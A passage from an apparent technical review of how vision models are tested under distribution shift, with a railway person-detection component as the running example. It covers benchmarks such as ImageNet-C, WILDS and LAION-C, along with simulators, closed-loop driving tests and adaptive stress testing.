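| VLCS | Everyday objects | 2,656 | 800 (30%) |
| Camelyon17, hospital 4 | Tumour in tissue | 129,838 | 35,000 (27%) |
| Terra Incognita | Animals in camera traps | 6,122 | 1,500 (25%) |
| PACS | Objects in sketches | 3,929 | 250 (6%) |

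Several checks suggest that the reversal is not just a result of telling the program to find one. Random subsets kept the positive correlation, and the examples that most models got wrong had a correlation near zero. The reversal also persisted, though it was weaker, when the program searched with one family of neural networks and the researchers checked it with another.

Wrong labels are another possible cause, because a better model disagrees with a wrong label more often. They could plausibly explain the result on a subset as small as the 250 sketches. To explain the chest X-ray result, a rough calculation suggests that more than half of the 55,000 labels would have to be wrong, which is hard to believe.

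It is less clear what the subsets have in common. In the X-ray set, Salaudeen and colleagues report that models with better overall performance did worse on patients with conditions of the pleura, the lining around the lungs. But one category of pleural conditions was nearly as common in the full set (61%) as in the subset (68%), so it is unlikely to be the whole explanation. When the researchers asked AI models to describe what set the chosen images apart, the descriptions were inconsistent. A tester can therefore learn that a component has a hidden weakness without learning which condition to add to the list.

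Two other papers offer reasons for such failures. In *Accuracy on the wrong line*, Sanyal, Hu and colleagues (2024) show that wrong labels in the training data, together with many irrelevant features, can be enough to turn the correlation negative. A model can use the irrelevant features to fit the wrong labels, which may reduce its accuracy only slightly on familiar data but greatly once those features change. Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues (2025) attribute the failures to the test sets. In *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?*, they derive the conditions under which a change of distribution reveals that a model relies on a shortcut, and show that the line disappears when those conditions hold. Most of the leading unfamiliar test sets they examined still show the line, which suggests that shortcuts also work on those sets. They recommend looking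 for natural upheavals, such as a pandemic, that break old correlations.

Some methods try to predict a model's accuracy in new conditions without any labels, for instance from how confident the model is or how often several models agree. This would be convenient for a railway, which has plenty of unlabelled images. *ODP-Bench* (2025), a comparison of such methods, found that they fail when the new data contain groups defined by a strong spurious correlation, which is where a tester would most want a warning. Five of the methods worked again when the groups were defined by object category instead, with average rank correlations between about 0.64 and 0.79.

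Even models trained on enormous collections from the web cannot be assumed to have seen nearly every condition. Salaudeen and colleagues tested models that link images with text, without training them specifically for the tasks. On the reversed subsets, the correlations for these models were positive, between 0.62 and 1.00. The team warns against reading this as robustness, because both halves of each data set were either unfamiliar to the models or in their training data, so the comparison between familiar and unfamiliar data no longer applied.

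*In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization* (2024) tested the role of web-scale data more directly. The study sorted LAION, a very large collection of web images, into natural photographs and renditions such as drawings, and trained CLIP, a widely used image-and-text model, on one kind at a time. CLIP then generalised to the other kind about as poorly as models trained on ImageNet, so its usual success with drawings seems to come from having seen many drawings in training. Web-scale training should therefore help with conditions that are common on the web, but these probably do not include a railway's own cameras and track, or a worker lying on a new inspection cart.

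## Fixed test sets built to be out of distribution

If ordinary test images contain too little snow, researchers can build a test set with much more of it. They make such sets either by altering existing images by rule, which takes little effort and usually keeps the labels correct, or by gathering real data from a hospital, region or camera that supplied no training data. In both cases they choose the conditions once and publish the examples, so everyone who uses the set runs the same test.

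### Altered images: ImageNet-C

*Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations* (Hendrycks and Dietterich, 2019) introduced ImageNet-C, which applies 15 kinds of corruption to ImageNet's validation photographs. Three kinds add noise, the random specks caused by poor light or data errors. Four add blur, like that from an out-of-focus lens, frosted glass, a moving camera or a zoom. Four imitate weather and daylight (snow, frost, fog and brightness). The other four change the contrast, stretch the image, make the pixels coarser or add JPEG compression. Each kind has five levels of severity, so every photograph has 75 altered versions.

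The original labels still apply because adding fog, for example, doesn't change what object is in the image. This is doubtful at the highest severity. *SwordBench* (2026), which uses ImageNet-C for a different purpose, leaves out severity 5 because the corruption often hides the object.

Some corruptions are harder than others, so Hendrycks and Dietterich compare each model with AlexNet, a network from 2012. Let E(s, c) be a model's error rate on corruption c at severity s. The corruption error is

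CE(c) = [E(1, c) + … + E(5, c)] for the model ÷ the same sum for AlexNet

and the mean corruption error is the average of CE over the 15 corruptions. Suppose two models have these error rates, in percent:

| | Clean images | Fog 1 | Fog 2 | Fog 3 | Fog 4 | Fog 5 | Sum for fog |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 40 | 50 | 60 | 70 | 80 | 90 | 350 |
| New model | 10 | 25 | 30 | 40 | 50 | 65 | 210 |

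The new model's corruption error for fog is 210/350, or 60%. If its figure for noise were 90% and there were no other corruptions, its mean corruption error would be 75%.

A second formula subtracts the clean error rate from each term, to measure how much the model deteriorates. In the example this gives (210 − 5 × 10)/(350 − 5 × 40) = 160/150, or 107%. The new model makes far fewer mistakes in fog than AlexNet, but fog raises its error rate slightly more. Hendrycks and Dietterich found the same pattern in real networks. ResNet-50, a popular later design, had a mean corruption error of 76.7% but a relative one of 105.0%. They concluded that its better results on corrupted images came mostly from better accuracy in general. A railway would care more about the absolute errors, since missing a person in fog is just as serious however well the component does in sunshine.

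The average score weights all 15 corruptions equally, so frosted glass counts as much as fog. Hendrycks and Dietterich, however, define robustness as average accuracy over corruptions weighted by their approximate real-world frequency. A railway operator could reweight the 15 results by how often each condition occurs on its line.

The test's rules discourage training on its 15 corruptions. Earlier experiments had shown that a model trained on one kind of blur does not necessarily perform well on other kinds, so training on the test corruptions would make a model look more robust than it is. Developers can use four extra corruptions for tuning, such as spatter on the lens.

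Hendrycks and Dietterich also built ImageNet-P, in which each photograph becomes a short sequence of slightly changed frames. They count how often a model changes its answer from one frame to the next, which doesn't require knowing the correct label. In some sequences the scale of the image changes gradually, much as a person grows larger in the view of a camera on an approaching train. On these, the small network ResNet-18 changed its answer between neighbouring frames 15.6% of the time.

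Scores on ImageNet-C have since improved greatly. *DINOv3* (2025) reports an error of 19.6, presumably the mean corruption error, for a large vision model from Meta, compared with 24.1 for its predecessor. However, *Prototype-Based Test-Time Adaptation of Vision-Language Models* (2026) reports that a version of CLIP classified only 25.7% of ImageNet-C images correctly on average, ranging from 13.0% with Gaussian noise to 55.0% with changed brightness.

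The formula is still used beyond the original set. *VLM-RobustBench* (2026) applies it to models that answer questions about images, with 49 corruption types. On one set of questions, the best model, Qwen3-VL-30B, made 62.9% as many errors as the reference model. On a harder set, the lowest figure was 85.0%.

### Real data from elsewhere: WILDS

Koh, Sagawa and colleagues (2020), in *WILDS*, assembled ten data sets in which the change comes from the world rather than from a program. Every example carries a domain d, such as the hospital or camera it came from. If P_d is the distribution of examples in domain d, the training data follow a mixture

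P_train = Σ q_d · P_d

where the weights q_d are the shares of the domains. The test data follow a mixture with other weights. In some of the data sets the test domains have weight zero in training, so the model meets a new hospital or a new camera. In others the domains are all familiar, and the score is the model's result on the one where it does worst.

| Data set | Task | What is new in the test | Familiar | Unfamiliar |
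|---|---|---|---|---|
| Camelyon17 | Find tumour in tissue | Hospital | 93.2 | 70.3 |
| iWildCam | Name the animal | Camera | 47.0 | 31.0 |
| GlobalWheat | Find heads of wheat | Country | 63.3 | 49.6 |
| RxRx1 | Identify a genetic treatment | Laboratory batch | 39.8 | 29.9 |
| Py150 | Complete program code | Code repository | 75.4 | 67.9 |

The figures are accuracies in percent, except for iWildCam's, which is a macro F1 score. Macro F1 combines missed animals and false alarms into one score for each species, then averages these scores, so a rare species counts as much as a common one.

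These gaps don't measure how often a change of place or equipment lowers performance, because Koh and colleagues kept only data sets with a substantial drop. They examined several others with small drops, including driving images from different locations, but left them out.

Camelyon17 consists of about 456,000 small patches cut from 50 microscope slides of lymph nodes, ten from each of five Dutch hospitals. The model has to predict whether the centre of a patch contains tumour. Three hospitals supply the training data, and developers use data from a fourth to choose settings. The fifth supplies the test set, and Koh and colleagues chose it because its patches looked the most different. Over ten training runs, the model's accuracy averaged 93.2% on the first three hospitals, 84.9% on the fourth and 70.3% on the fifth.

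Koh and colleagues tested whether the fifth hospital's slides are simply harder, as many of the photographs in the rebuilt ImageNet turned out to be, by moving one of its ten slides into the training data. Accuracy on the other nine rose from 71.0% to 82.9%, which difficulty alone would not explain. This 12-point rise is also a safer estimate of the hospital's effect than the 23-point gap in the table. The patches behind the 93.2% came from the same slides as the training patches, so part of the gap may reflect new slides rather than a new hospital. The 12 points are probably an underestimate, since one slide gives the model little to learn from.

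The test is less precise than its number of patches suggests. The fifth hospital contributes 85,054 patches but only ten slides, and *PRISM* (2026), a comparison of models for pathology, notes that each hospital's tumour patches are concentrated in two or three slides. The result for a new hospital therefore depends heavily on a few tumours. More patches from the same slides would add little, as with the railway frames from a single journey.

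The data sets are still difficult for many models. *Transfer Calibrated Prediction Powered Inference* (2026) retrained the original type of network and got 96.6% on familiar hospitals, 78.7% on the fourth and 67.3% on the fifth. *PRISM* transferred eight newer pathology models between the hospitals and found that the reliability of their confidence depended mostly on the target hospital. On iWildCam, *Sparse Autoencoders enable Robust and Interpretable Fine-tuning of CLIP models* (Morelli, Uselis and colleagues, 2026) reports 49.6 on familiar cameras and 38.1 on new ones, a gap of about 11 points, down from 16.

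### LAION-C: a test for models trained on the web

ImageNet-C is out of distribution for models trained on ImageNet, whose photographs are mostly clear. Models trained on images from the web, however, have seen many blurred, foggy and heavily compressed pictures. Their high scores may mean that they handle unfamiliar images well, or only that they have seen similar distortions in training. *LAION-C* (Li, Klein and colleagues, 2025) tries to avoid this problem by using distortions so strange that they should be very rare even on the web.

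They designed six:

- Mosaic replaces each tile of the image with a piece of another photograph of similar average colour.
- Glitched shifts strips of the image sideways and moves the colour channels apart.
- Vertical Lines redraws the image as short, bent line segments.
- Geometric Shapes covers it with 150 to 1,000 squares, circles and stars.
- Stickers covers it with 100 to 1,200 small pieces of other photographs.
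- Luminance Checkerboard makes alternate squares of a grid much lighter or darker.

Each distortion has five strengths. The team set the strongest so that either people or a mid-sized vision model would do no better than guessing. To make the task manageable for people, they grouped 285 ImageNet classes into 16 broad ones, such as dog, boat and chair. Each broad class has 273 photographs, and applying all six distortions at every strength gives 131,040 images.

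Three kinds of evidence suggest that LAION-C differs more from LAION than ImageNet-C does. LAION is the web collection on which many of the models were trained. For the simplest kind of evidence, Li and colleagues searched LAION for the names of ImageNet-C's corruptions and easily found similar pictures. The search doesn't show how common such pictures are in LAION.

They also compared difficulty, using the same 16 classes for both sets. Strong models had levelled off at high accuracy on ImageNet-C but differed widely on LAION-C. This is weaker evidence of unfamiliarity than it looks, because the designers deliberately made LAION-C hard, and an image can be hard without being unfamiliar, as with a dark photograph of a black cat.

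The last comparison measures distance. A CLIP network turned every image into a list of numbers, its features, and the researchers summarised each collection by the mean μ and covariance Σ of those lists. The Fréchet distance between two collections is

|μ₁ − μ₂|² + Tr(Σ₁ + Σ₂ − 2(Σ₁Σ₂)^½)

which is zero when the means and covariances match. It was about 70 between LAION and LAION-C and about 40 between LAION and ImageNet-C. The order is informative, but the sizes are harder to interpret. Part of the 40 presumably comes from ImageNet's choice of subjects rather than from its corruptions, and a distance between averages cannot rule out a few thousand glitched pictures somewhere in LAION. Together the three comparisons make the claim plausible, and the distance carries most of the weight.

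Li and colleagues tested 58 vision models and 19 people, who completed 11,400 trials in a darkened laboratory. In each trial, a person saw an image for 2.5 seconds and then had two seconds to click on one of 16 icons. The table gives the percentage of correct answers, averaged over the five distortion strengths. For models, it shows the best score on each distortion among those whose results the paper lists in full.

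| Distortion | Best model | Best person | Average person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mosaic | 53.6 | 58.0 | 50.8 |
| Vertical Lines | 58.2 | 55.3 | 43.6 |
| Glitched | 78.2 | 78.7 | 71.0 |
| Luminance Checkerboard | 98.6 | 63.4 | 53.1 |
| Geometric Shapes | 81.0 | 40.4 | 34.3 |
| Stickers | 53.4 | 35.7 | 29.1 |

Across all six distortions, the best single model was right 67.5% of the time and ResNet-50 was right 19.9% of the time. The best human figure was 55.2%. A few years earlier, people had been far ahead of the best models on distorted images.

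The models' lead comes entirely from the checkerboard and the two distortions that cover the object. On the other three distortions, the best person and the best model scored within five points of each other. The 55.2% is an average of the best person's score on each distortion, not one person's score. Each participant did ten blocks of 60 images and saw at most two distortions, so each best score is the highest among only about six people.

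At full strength, Stickers hides about 92% of the object, and Li and colleagues think some models succeed through a shortcut, using the bits of background that remain visible. Boats in these photographs are usually on water, just as the bears in the earlier example were usually in snow. A high score on Stickers is therefore poor evidence that a model would find a half-hidden person in an unusual place.

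The models and the people also made different mistakes. Li and colleagues measured this with κ = (p_o − p_e)/(1 − p_e), where p_o is how often two observers are both right or both wrong and p_e is how often that would happen by chance. Two observers who are each right 60% of the time would agree on 52% of images by chance. If they actually agree on 66%, κ is 0.14/0.48, or about 0.29. Between models and people, κ stayed below about 0.45, where 1 would mean they made mistakes on exactly the same images. The difference might help an operator that relies on a driver to catch the component's errors, but it also makes those errors harder for the driver to anticipate.

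To check that the distorted images still contained enough information to be classified, the team trained one large model on 336,000 ImageNet pictures with the same six distortions. Its average accuracy across the six rose from 57% to 88%, while its accuracy on clean images hardly changed. If a future web collection contained many such pictures, a model's score could therefore rise by 30 points without the model becoming better at handling unexpected inputs.

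### What remains unfamiliar as training data grow

As training collections cover more of what cameras ordinarily record, testers have to rely more on images that no camera would produce. A realistic foggy image may no longer be unfamiliar to the model, while a human figure assembled from tiles of other photographs will never appear on a real railway line. This seems to be a real dilemma, though it is narrower than it first appears.

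If the railway can name a condition, such as fog, a component can be trained on it and still be fairly tested on it, provided that the test images themselves were not in the training data. The operator wants the component to cope with fog, even if it does so because it has seen a great deal of it. ImageNet-C therefore remains a reasonable check on blur. However, once a component has seen the conditions in a test set, its results no longer provide evidence about how it would handle conditions that nobody named.

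Images from hospital slides, wildlife cameras and track-facing railway cameras are rare on the web, which may be why the performance gaps in WILDS have lasted longer. But once such data are published, later training sets collected from the web can include them, which is one argument for keeping test sets secret.

Test sets can also be built from real images that models often get wrong. ImageNet-A consists of unusual photographs that most models of its time misclassified, though the best model in the comparison by *DINOv3* now gets 89.0% of them right. *OODBench* (2026) tests models that take both images and text. GPT-4o (2024) scored about 93% on its familiar examples and 58% and 42% on two unfamiliar groups. The questions appear to have two equally common answers, so 42% is worse than guessing, and the images in that group must mislead the model. Such images are useful for finding weaknesses,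 but they are little help in estimating how often a component will fail in service, because their share of the test is unrelated to how often they occur in the world.

Li and colleagues argue that artificial distortions test general abilities. Mosaic and Stickers require a model to take in the whole image instead of being misled by local detail. Geometric Shapes requires it to recognise an object from its visible parts, and the checkerboard requires it to adjust to local changes in lighting. A railway component needs all of these abilities, for instance when a signal cabinet hides a person's legs or the shadow of a lattice bridge falls across the track. By this argument, a distortion can test a relevant ability without resembling a real railway scene.

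Its weak point is that results on the artificial task may not carry over to the real one, and the evidence on whether they do is mixed. Koh and colleagues cite work in which training with artificial blur improved results on real blurry photographs, but also a method that made models more robust on a standard image set and consistently less robust on satellite images. Even two artificial tests can disagree. Among 40 models that did reasonably well on ImageNet-C, the Kendall rank correlation between ImageNet-C and LAION-C was 0.66, which means that the two tests ranked about one pair of models in six in opposite order. A supplier's lead on LAION-C is therefore a reason to expect somewhat better handling of unexpected conditions, but it doesn't replace tests on the line. To find out how well such a lead predicts real performance, someone would have to rank the same models on real conditions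 that were new to all of them.

### What a safety benchmark would contain

ImageNet-C, WILDS and LAION-C were made for research on learning algorithms, and a regulator would need a different kind of data set. The National Academies committee found that few public data sets exist for safety-critical systems. It said the makers of such a data set should divide the task into scenarios, state how severe the harm could be in each, and give a range of probabilities for the scenarios, because nobody knows exactly how often each will occur. The machine learning component has to keep risk, meaning harm times probability, below a set tolerance throughout that range.

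In symbols, let q_s be the probability of scenario s, e_s the component's error rate in it and h_s the harm an error would cause. One way to write the requirement is

Σ q_s · e_s · h_s ≤ τ for every q in the range Q

where τ is the tolerance. Suppose the railway has three scenarios in which a person is on the track, and the tolerance is 0.03 units of harm per person encountered:

| Scenario | Share, usual year | Share, hard winter | People missed | Harm of a miss |
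|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open line, clear | 60% | 35% | 0.1% | 10 |
| Open line, snow | 5% | 30% | 2% | 10 |
| Slow approach to a station | 35% | 35% | 1% | 2 |

In a usual year the risk is 0.006 + 0.010 + 0.007 = 0.023, and the component passes. In a hard winter it is 0.0035 + 0.060 + 0.007, or about 0.07, and the component fails. The risk triples, but overall accuracy falls only from 99.5% to 99.0%. Because the sum is linear in the probabilities, the highest risk always occurs at an extreme point of the range, so the tester doesn't have to try every possible winter.

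| | Scenarios | Severity of harm | Scenario probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-C | 75 alterations of an image | None | One mix, with equal weights |
| WILDS | Hospitals, cameras, regions, groups of people | None | An average, or the worst group |
| LAION-C | 30 alterations of an image | None | One mix, with equal weights |
| The committee's proposal | Situations within a task | Stated for each scenario | A range, with a tolerance throughout |

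WILDS comes closest to the formula. If every error does equal harm and any mix of groups is possible, the formula's highest risk is the error rate in the worst group, which several WILDS data sets report. In CivilComments, its set of online comments, a model averaged 92.2% accuracy but got only 56.0% on the worst group. Allowing any mix of groups is a harsher assumption than the committee's, since the mix could consist entirely of the worst group. However, WILDS sets no tolerance and has no measure of harm. The closest it has to such a measure is iWildCam's equal weighting of species, which Koh and colleagues chose because rare animals are often the most important to monitor.

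None of the three sets includes harm, partly because the harm from an error depends on how the model is used, not on the image. Mistaking a boat for a chair in a photo album harms nobody, for example. Someone who knows the railway would therefore have to supply the figures in the h column. The committee also wants such benchmarks for components that detect novelty, detect when a system has left its operational domain, learn to control a machine by trial and reward, or model what a human user knows. ImageNet-C, WILDS and LAION-C test only a model's predictions.

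The committee's proposal would need enough labelled examples of every scenario, including rare and dangerous ones, to estimate the error rate in each. Blur is easy to add to photographs, but the committee notes that simple image alterations often cannot reproduce real changes such as weather. Collecting real data avoids that problem, but it took five hospitals to produce the 50 slides of Camelyon17, and a railway cannot safely put people in front of trains in a snowstorm to collect images.

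## Image corruptions and simulators: generators whose conditions are set by hand

A railway operator that can't photograph people in front of trains in a snowstorm can generate the images instead, by altering real photographs or simulating the whole scene. Either way, the tester sets each condition as a number, such as 600 metres of visibility or a person 200 metres away. ImageNet-C also adds fog by rule, but its five severity levels don't correspond to particular visibility distances, so an operator can't use a score on it to decide when to slow the trains.

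### Altering real photographs

The Natural Robustness Toolkit (NRTK) is free software from the company Kitware for altering test images. Its simplest functions take one number. In checkmaite's *NRTK Tutorial*, for example, a brightness factor of 0.5 halves an image's brightness. Other functions model a camera's physics. According to NRTK's documentation, the tester specifies a sensor's altitude, focal length, aperture, pixel spacing and noise, and the program redraws the photograph roughly as that sensor would have recorded it. Ordinary image libraries can rotate a picture or add noise, but according to NRTK's *Concepts of Robustness in Computer Vision*, they do not model particular sensors.

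Pixel spacing shows why this is useful. The width of an object in pixels is

w = S · f / (D · p)

where S is the object's width, f the focal length, D the distance and p the spacing of the pixels on the sensor. Suppose a person half a metre wide stands 200 metres from a camera with a 50-millimetre lens and pixels 0.005 millimetres apart. The person is 25 pixels wide. If the railway is considering a cheaper sensor with pixels twice as far apart, the tester can double p, which shrinks the person to about 12 pixels, and find out whether the component still works before anyone buys the sensor. The program can only discard detail, not restore it, so the source photographs should have as few defects as possible.

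In a sweep, the tester repeats a test while changing one number. In *How to Stress-Test Your AI Models Without Collecting New Data*, RichardWebster and Veenhuis added haze to a drone photograph at 30 strengths, from 0 to 2.7. They ran an object detector on each version and scored it by average precision, which falls when the detector misses objects or reports false ones. The score fell almost linearly and reached zero at a strength of about 2.5. For a hypothetical test report, they concluded that the detector works in light haze, misses small and background objects at about 1.0, and needs additional support above 1.5.

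The demonstration used a single photograph and treated the detector's own results on the clear version (five people, fifteen cars, two trucks and a motorcycle) as the right answers. The score therefore measures how much the results change rather than how often they are right, and a person the detector misses in clear air doesn't lower it. RichardWebster and Veenhuis attribute the early loss of background objects to haze that thickens with distance. However, their printed code sets no distances, and without them the program treats the scene as flat. The background objects may have disappeared first because they were small.

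They also varied the number of water droplets on the lens from 0 to 275. The resulting curve was less regular, because a droplet in front of a car does more harm than one in front of the sky. They advise repeating the test with several random droplet placements.

### A fog limit for the railway

A train driver cannot measure a haze strength of 1.5, so the railway needs a sweep in units it can use. In uniform fog, an object at distance d keeps a fraction e^(−βd) of its contrast, where β describes how thick the fog is. Meteorologists define visibility V as roughly the distance at which 5% of the contrast is left. Since ln 0.05 ≈ −3, β is about 3/V.

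Suppose the railway has 1,000 clear photographs, each of a different person 200 metres away, and requires the component to detect at least 95% of the people. The tester adds fog at seven levels. The detection rates in this example are invented.

| Visibility | Contrast left at 200 m | People detected |
|---|---|---|
| Clear | 100% | 99.0% |
| 2,000 m | 74% | 98.7% |
| 1,000 m | 55% | 98.0% |
| 600 m | 37% | 96.6% |
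| 500 m | 30% | 94.8% |
| 400 m | 22% | 90.5% |
| 300 m | 14% | 73.0% |
| 200 m | 5% | 21.0% |

At 600 metres, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 95.5% to 97.7%, so the component passes, but it fails at 500 metres. The railway can therefore set its limit at 600 metres, install visibility sensors beside the track, and have trains slow down when visibility drops below the limit. The railway could not have chosen this limit from the average over the seven foggy levels, which is about 82%.

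The limit applies only while other conditions stay as they were in the photographs. If the railway took them all around noon, the limit might be 900 metres in low sun. *Beyond Single-Axis Testing* (2026) tests for such interactions in models that control a robot arm from camera images and a written instruction. It applies six disturbances to each of 400 starting configurations, first one at a time and then all together. The railway could do the same with fog, low sun and a dirty lens. If the component detects a person under each condition separately but not under all three together, the separate limits are too generous.

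### Rendered scenes

Testers cannot easily move a person or add a new inspection cart by altering a photograph, so they need an entirely computer-generated scene for these changes. In *Synthetic data generation for the continuous development and testing*, Schuster, Hagmanns and colleagues built such scenes for a 24-ton autonomous excavator that has to find waste barrels in a landfill.

They begin with a situation that an expert describes in words, such as a half-buried barrel in the rain. They list what can vary in it and give each item a range of values. A program then picks one value for each item and writes them to a scene description file. It fetches the objects from a library of three-dimensional models, called assets. The barrel is a single asset with interchangeable shapes and colours. A game engine draws the landscape, weather and light. The program places virtual sensors where the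 real excavator carries its two cameras and four lidars. For each lidar, it traces simulated laser beams until they hit something.

Labelling the images takes little extra work. Each virtual camera is paired with a second one that draws every object in its own flat colour, so the program can record which pixels belong to a barrel, for example. But these labels can include objects that are barely visible. If a bush hides all but three pixels of a track worker, the program still labels him as a person, though three pixels are too few to identify him. The tester has to decide how much of a person must be visible before a miss counts as an error.

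Schuster and colleagues gave all values within a range the same probability, which is sensible for finding weaknesses. But this makes heavy rain as common as light rain, so without reweighting, the average score doesn't estimate how often the excavator will miss barrels at a real landfill.

Ebadi, Rosell and colleagues (2023), in *Data synthetization for verification and validation of Machine Learning based systems*, used a similar method for a traffic camera that reads licence plates. They modelled a real travel centre in Gothenburg with 4,782 objects and 20.2 million polygons, the small flat surfaces that make up the objects. Their program varies a scene by adding random amounts to its settings, within limits that experts choose. These must be wide enough to challenge the camera but narrow enough to stay inside the operational design domain. The program also generates the text on the plates,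 so it can check whether the camera's software reads each plate correctly as well as whether it finds the plate in the right place. One measure counts a plate only if the software locates it accurately and reads every character correctly.

### Six detectors in simulated weather

Ngu, Taparia and colleagues (2025), in *Multiple Distribution Shift*, used rendered scenes to study how detectors perform in weather absent from their training data. Their data set, MDS-A, contains views from a simulated drone looking straight down on a city. They made six training sets of 1,000 images each, one without weather effects and one each dominated by dust, fog, falling maple leaves, rain and snow. They trained a separate detector on each set to find pedestrians, vehicles, nature and construction.

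They tested each detector on 100 new images of its own weather and on three sets of 1,000 images in which several weather effects could be strong at once. The table gives F1 scores, the harmonic mean of precision (the share of reported objects that are correct) and recall (the share of real objects that the detector finds).

| Training weather | Own weather | Mixed set 1 | Mixed set 2 | Mixed set 3 |
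|---|---|---|---|---|
| No effects | 0.68 | 0.31 | 0.15 | 0.41 |
| Snow | 0.72 | 0.57 | 0.32 | 0.57 |
| Dust | 0.70 | 0.57 | 0.32 | 0.52 |
| Maple leaves | 0.73 | 0.57 | 0.32 | 0.57 |
| Rain | 0.70 | 0.57 | 0.32 | 0.52 |
| Fog | 0.67 | 0.55 | 0.31 | 0.48 |

The detector trained without weather scored about as well as the others on its own test set, so a developer who tested it only in clear conditions would not have known that it did much worse in mixed weather. On mixed set 2, it found 14% of the objects, and only 16% of its detections were correct.

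The five weather-trained detectors did about equally well on the first two mixed sets. Each of their training sets also contained low levels of the other four effects, so the rain detector had also been trained on a little snow. The experiment shows that including some weather in training helps a great deal. Whether training on one kind of weather, such as rain, prepares a detector for another, such as snow, remains unclear because Ngu and colleagues did not report how each detector did in the others' dominant weather.

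The mixed sets also don't show which combination of effects lowers the scores. Scores on set 2 are little more than half of those on set 1, and the cause could be one very strong effect or two that interact. A simulator is well suited to finding out, because a tester can raise two settings at a time and hold the rest at zero.

Ngu and colleagues then added rules for rejecting implausible detections, such as those in which a pedestrian and a vehicle overlap. For the detector trained without weather, the rules raised precision on mixed set 2 from 0.16 to 0.54, while recall fell from 0.14 to 0.13. The rules removed many false detections but could not recover objects the detector had missed.

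### Errors that build up

All these tests score one image at a time, but in many systems the component's output changes what the camera sees next. If a steering model turns slightly too far left, its next image comes from a point further left. On a recording, the next image comes from wherever the human driver was, usually the middle of the lane, so the model's mistake doesn't affect the images that follow.

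Suppose a model steers a car ten times a second, and each steering error moves the car two centimetres sideways. If the errors alternate between left and right, the car never strays more than two centimetres. If they all go left and nothing corrects them, the car is a metre off course after five seconds. Two models that err in these two ways could have the same average squared error on a recording. The drifting model may also get worse as it drifts, because its training images probably contain few views from the edge of the road. To tell the two models apart, the tester needs a closed-loop test, in which the model's output determines its next input.

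Lambertenghi, Weil and Stocco (2026), in *Real-World Perturbation Testing of Autonomous Driving Systems*, compared tests on recorded data with live tests on a real car. They collected 72 ways of altering camera images or lidar measurements, such as blur, snow and missing laser beams. They first applied these to a recording of about two minutes. They then took the ones that ran fast enough and applied them to live sensor data while the car drove along a public street at 20 km/h. Of the two driving systems they tested, one turned camera images directly into steering commands, and the other used lidar to detect objects and then planned a path around them.

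For the camera system, the rank correlation between error on the recording and failure on the road was 0.56, where 1 would mean the same order and 0 no relation. For the lidar system, the correlation between lost detections and failure was 0.40. Some individual results were further apart than these figures suggest:

| Alteration | Effect on the recording | Result on the road |
|---|---|---|
| Camera: high-pass filter | Average squared steering error 0.10 | Collision after 96% of the route, at full strength |
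| Camera: raindrops | Average squared steering error 0.80 | Route completed at full strength |
| Lidar: uniform noise | 94% of detections kept | Collision after 10% of the route, at one strength |
| Lidar: random thinning of points | 74% of detections kept | Route completed |

Lambertenghi and colleagues think the lidar system failed partly because parked vehicles briefly disappeared from its detections and then reappeared, which kept the planner from settling on a path. The average detection rate over a recording doesn't show this, because it can be the same for a detector that misses each vehicle in every twentieth frame and one that misses a vehicle for a whole second.

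The study probably somewhat understates how informative recordings are. Most settings appear to have been run on the road only once, so some of the mismatch may be luck, and all the runs were on the same street. But chance alone would not explain why a car completed the route after losing a quarter of its detections. Testing on recordings is still an easy way to screen out bad components, but passing such a test is weak evidence that a component is safe.

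Testing on a moving car also limits how realistic the alterations can be. Each alteration had to finish within 33 milliseconds for a camera image or 200 milliseconds for a lidar scan. Two physically detailed snow programs took about 22 and 36 seconds per scan, so the team added a faster method that keeps each lidar point at distance d with probability e^(−αd). With α at 0.01 per metre, 61% of points survive at 50 metres and 14% at 200 metres.

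Crude alterations can still be useful. After the team retrained the camera system on altered images, the system completed all twelve runs in conditions that included wet ground, mud on the windscreen, sun glare and real raindrops, while the original system completed only one. The result is limited to training on one street, but it suggests that the alterations had something in common with real bad weather.

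A simulator makes closed-loop tests cheaper and lets the tester intervene in the middle of a task. *LIBERO-Pro2.0* (2026), a set of tests for simulated robot arms, can move an object as the arm reaches for it, briefly block the camera or put an obstacle in the arm's path. *LIBERO-RIG* (2026) instead changes the robot's setup in eleven ways. Some of these changes, such as a slower controller, leave the camera image the same for a given position of the arm and the objects, so no collection of altered photographs could test for them.

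### Searching for failures

A good system rarely fails, so random simulations spend most of their time on uneventful runs. A search program can use the result of each run to choose the next one. *Generalizable Robustness Testing of DNN-Based Robotic Navigation Systems via XAI-Guided Search* (2026) applies this to a robot that steers by camera. Its method first finds the parts of the image that most influence the robot's steering, then evolves image alterations concentrated there. It scores each alteration over several scenes, because one that misleads the robot on one image often doesn't on another.

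Finding some failure is often too easy. An oncoming car can always swerve into the test car's lane at the last moment, and no driving system could avoid the crash. Lee, Mengshoel and colleagues (2018), in *Adaptive Stress Testing*, therefore search for the most likely failure. At each moment t, the simulator is in a state s_t, and the search program picks a disturbance x_t, such as a gust of wind or a pilot's late reaction. The aim is to

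maximise p(x₀ | s₀) · p(x₁ | s₁) · … · p(x_T | s_T), provided that the run ends in a failure

where p is the probability of each disturbance in the state where it occurs. They use reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and reward. The program's reward has three parts:

- at each step before the end, log p(x | s), so that unlikely disturbances cost more
- at the end, a fixed bonus if the system failed
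- at the end, a penalty equal to the miss distance if it didn't fail

The program uses the miss distance, such as how far apart two aircraft were at their closest, to measure whether it is getting nearer to a failure. The logarithms turn the product of probabilities into a sum. Suppose three mild gusts, each with probability 0.1, cause a collision, and so does a freak gust with probability 0.0001 followed by two ordinary moments, each with probability 0.9. The logarithms add up to −6.9 for the first sequence and −9.4 for the second, so the program ranks the three mild gusts higher. They are about twelve times as likely.

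Lee and colleagues applied the method to prototypes of ACAS X, a system that tells pilots how to avoid other aircraft. A failure was a near mid-air collision, which *The Adaptive Stress Testing Formulation* (2020) defines as two aircraft passing within 500 feet horizontally and 100 feet vertically of each other. The team received the prototype as a finished program and couldn't see its internal state, so they had the search choose the seeds of the simulator's random-number generator. The same seeds always produce the same encounter, so engineers can replay any failure exactly. Another version of the method searches for encounters in which ACAS X fails but its predecessor does not, which an authority would want to know about before replacing the older system.

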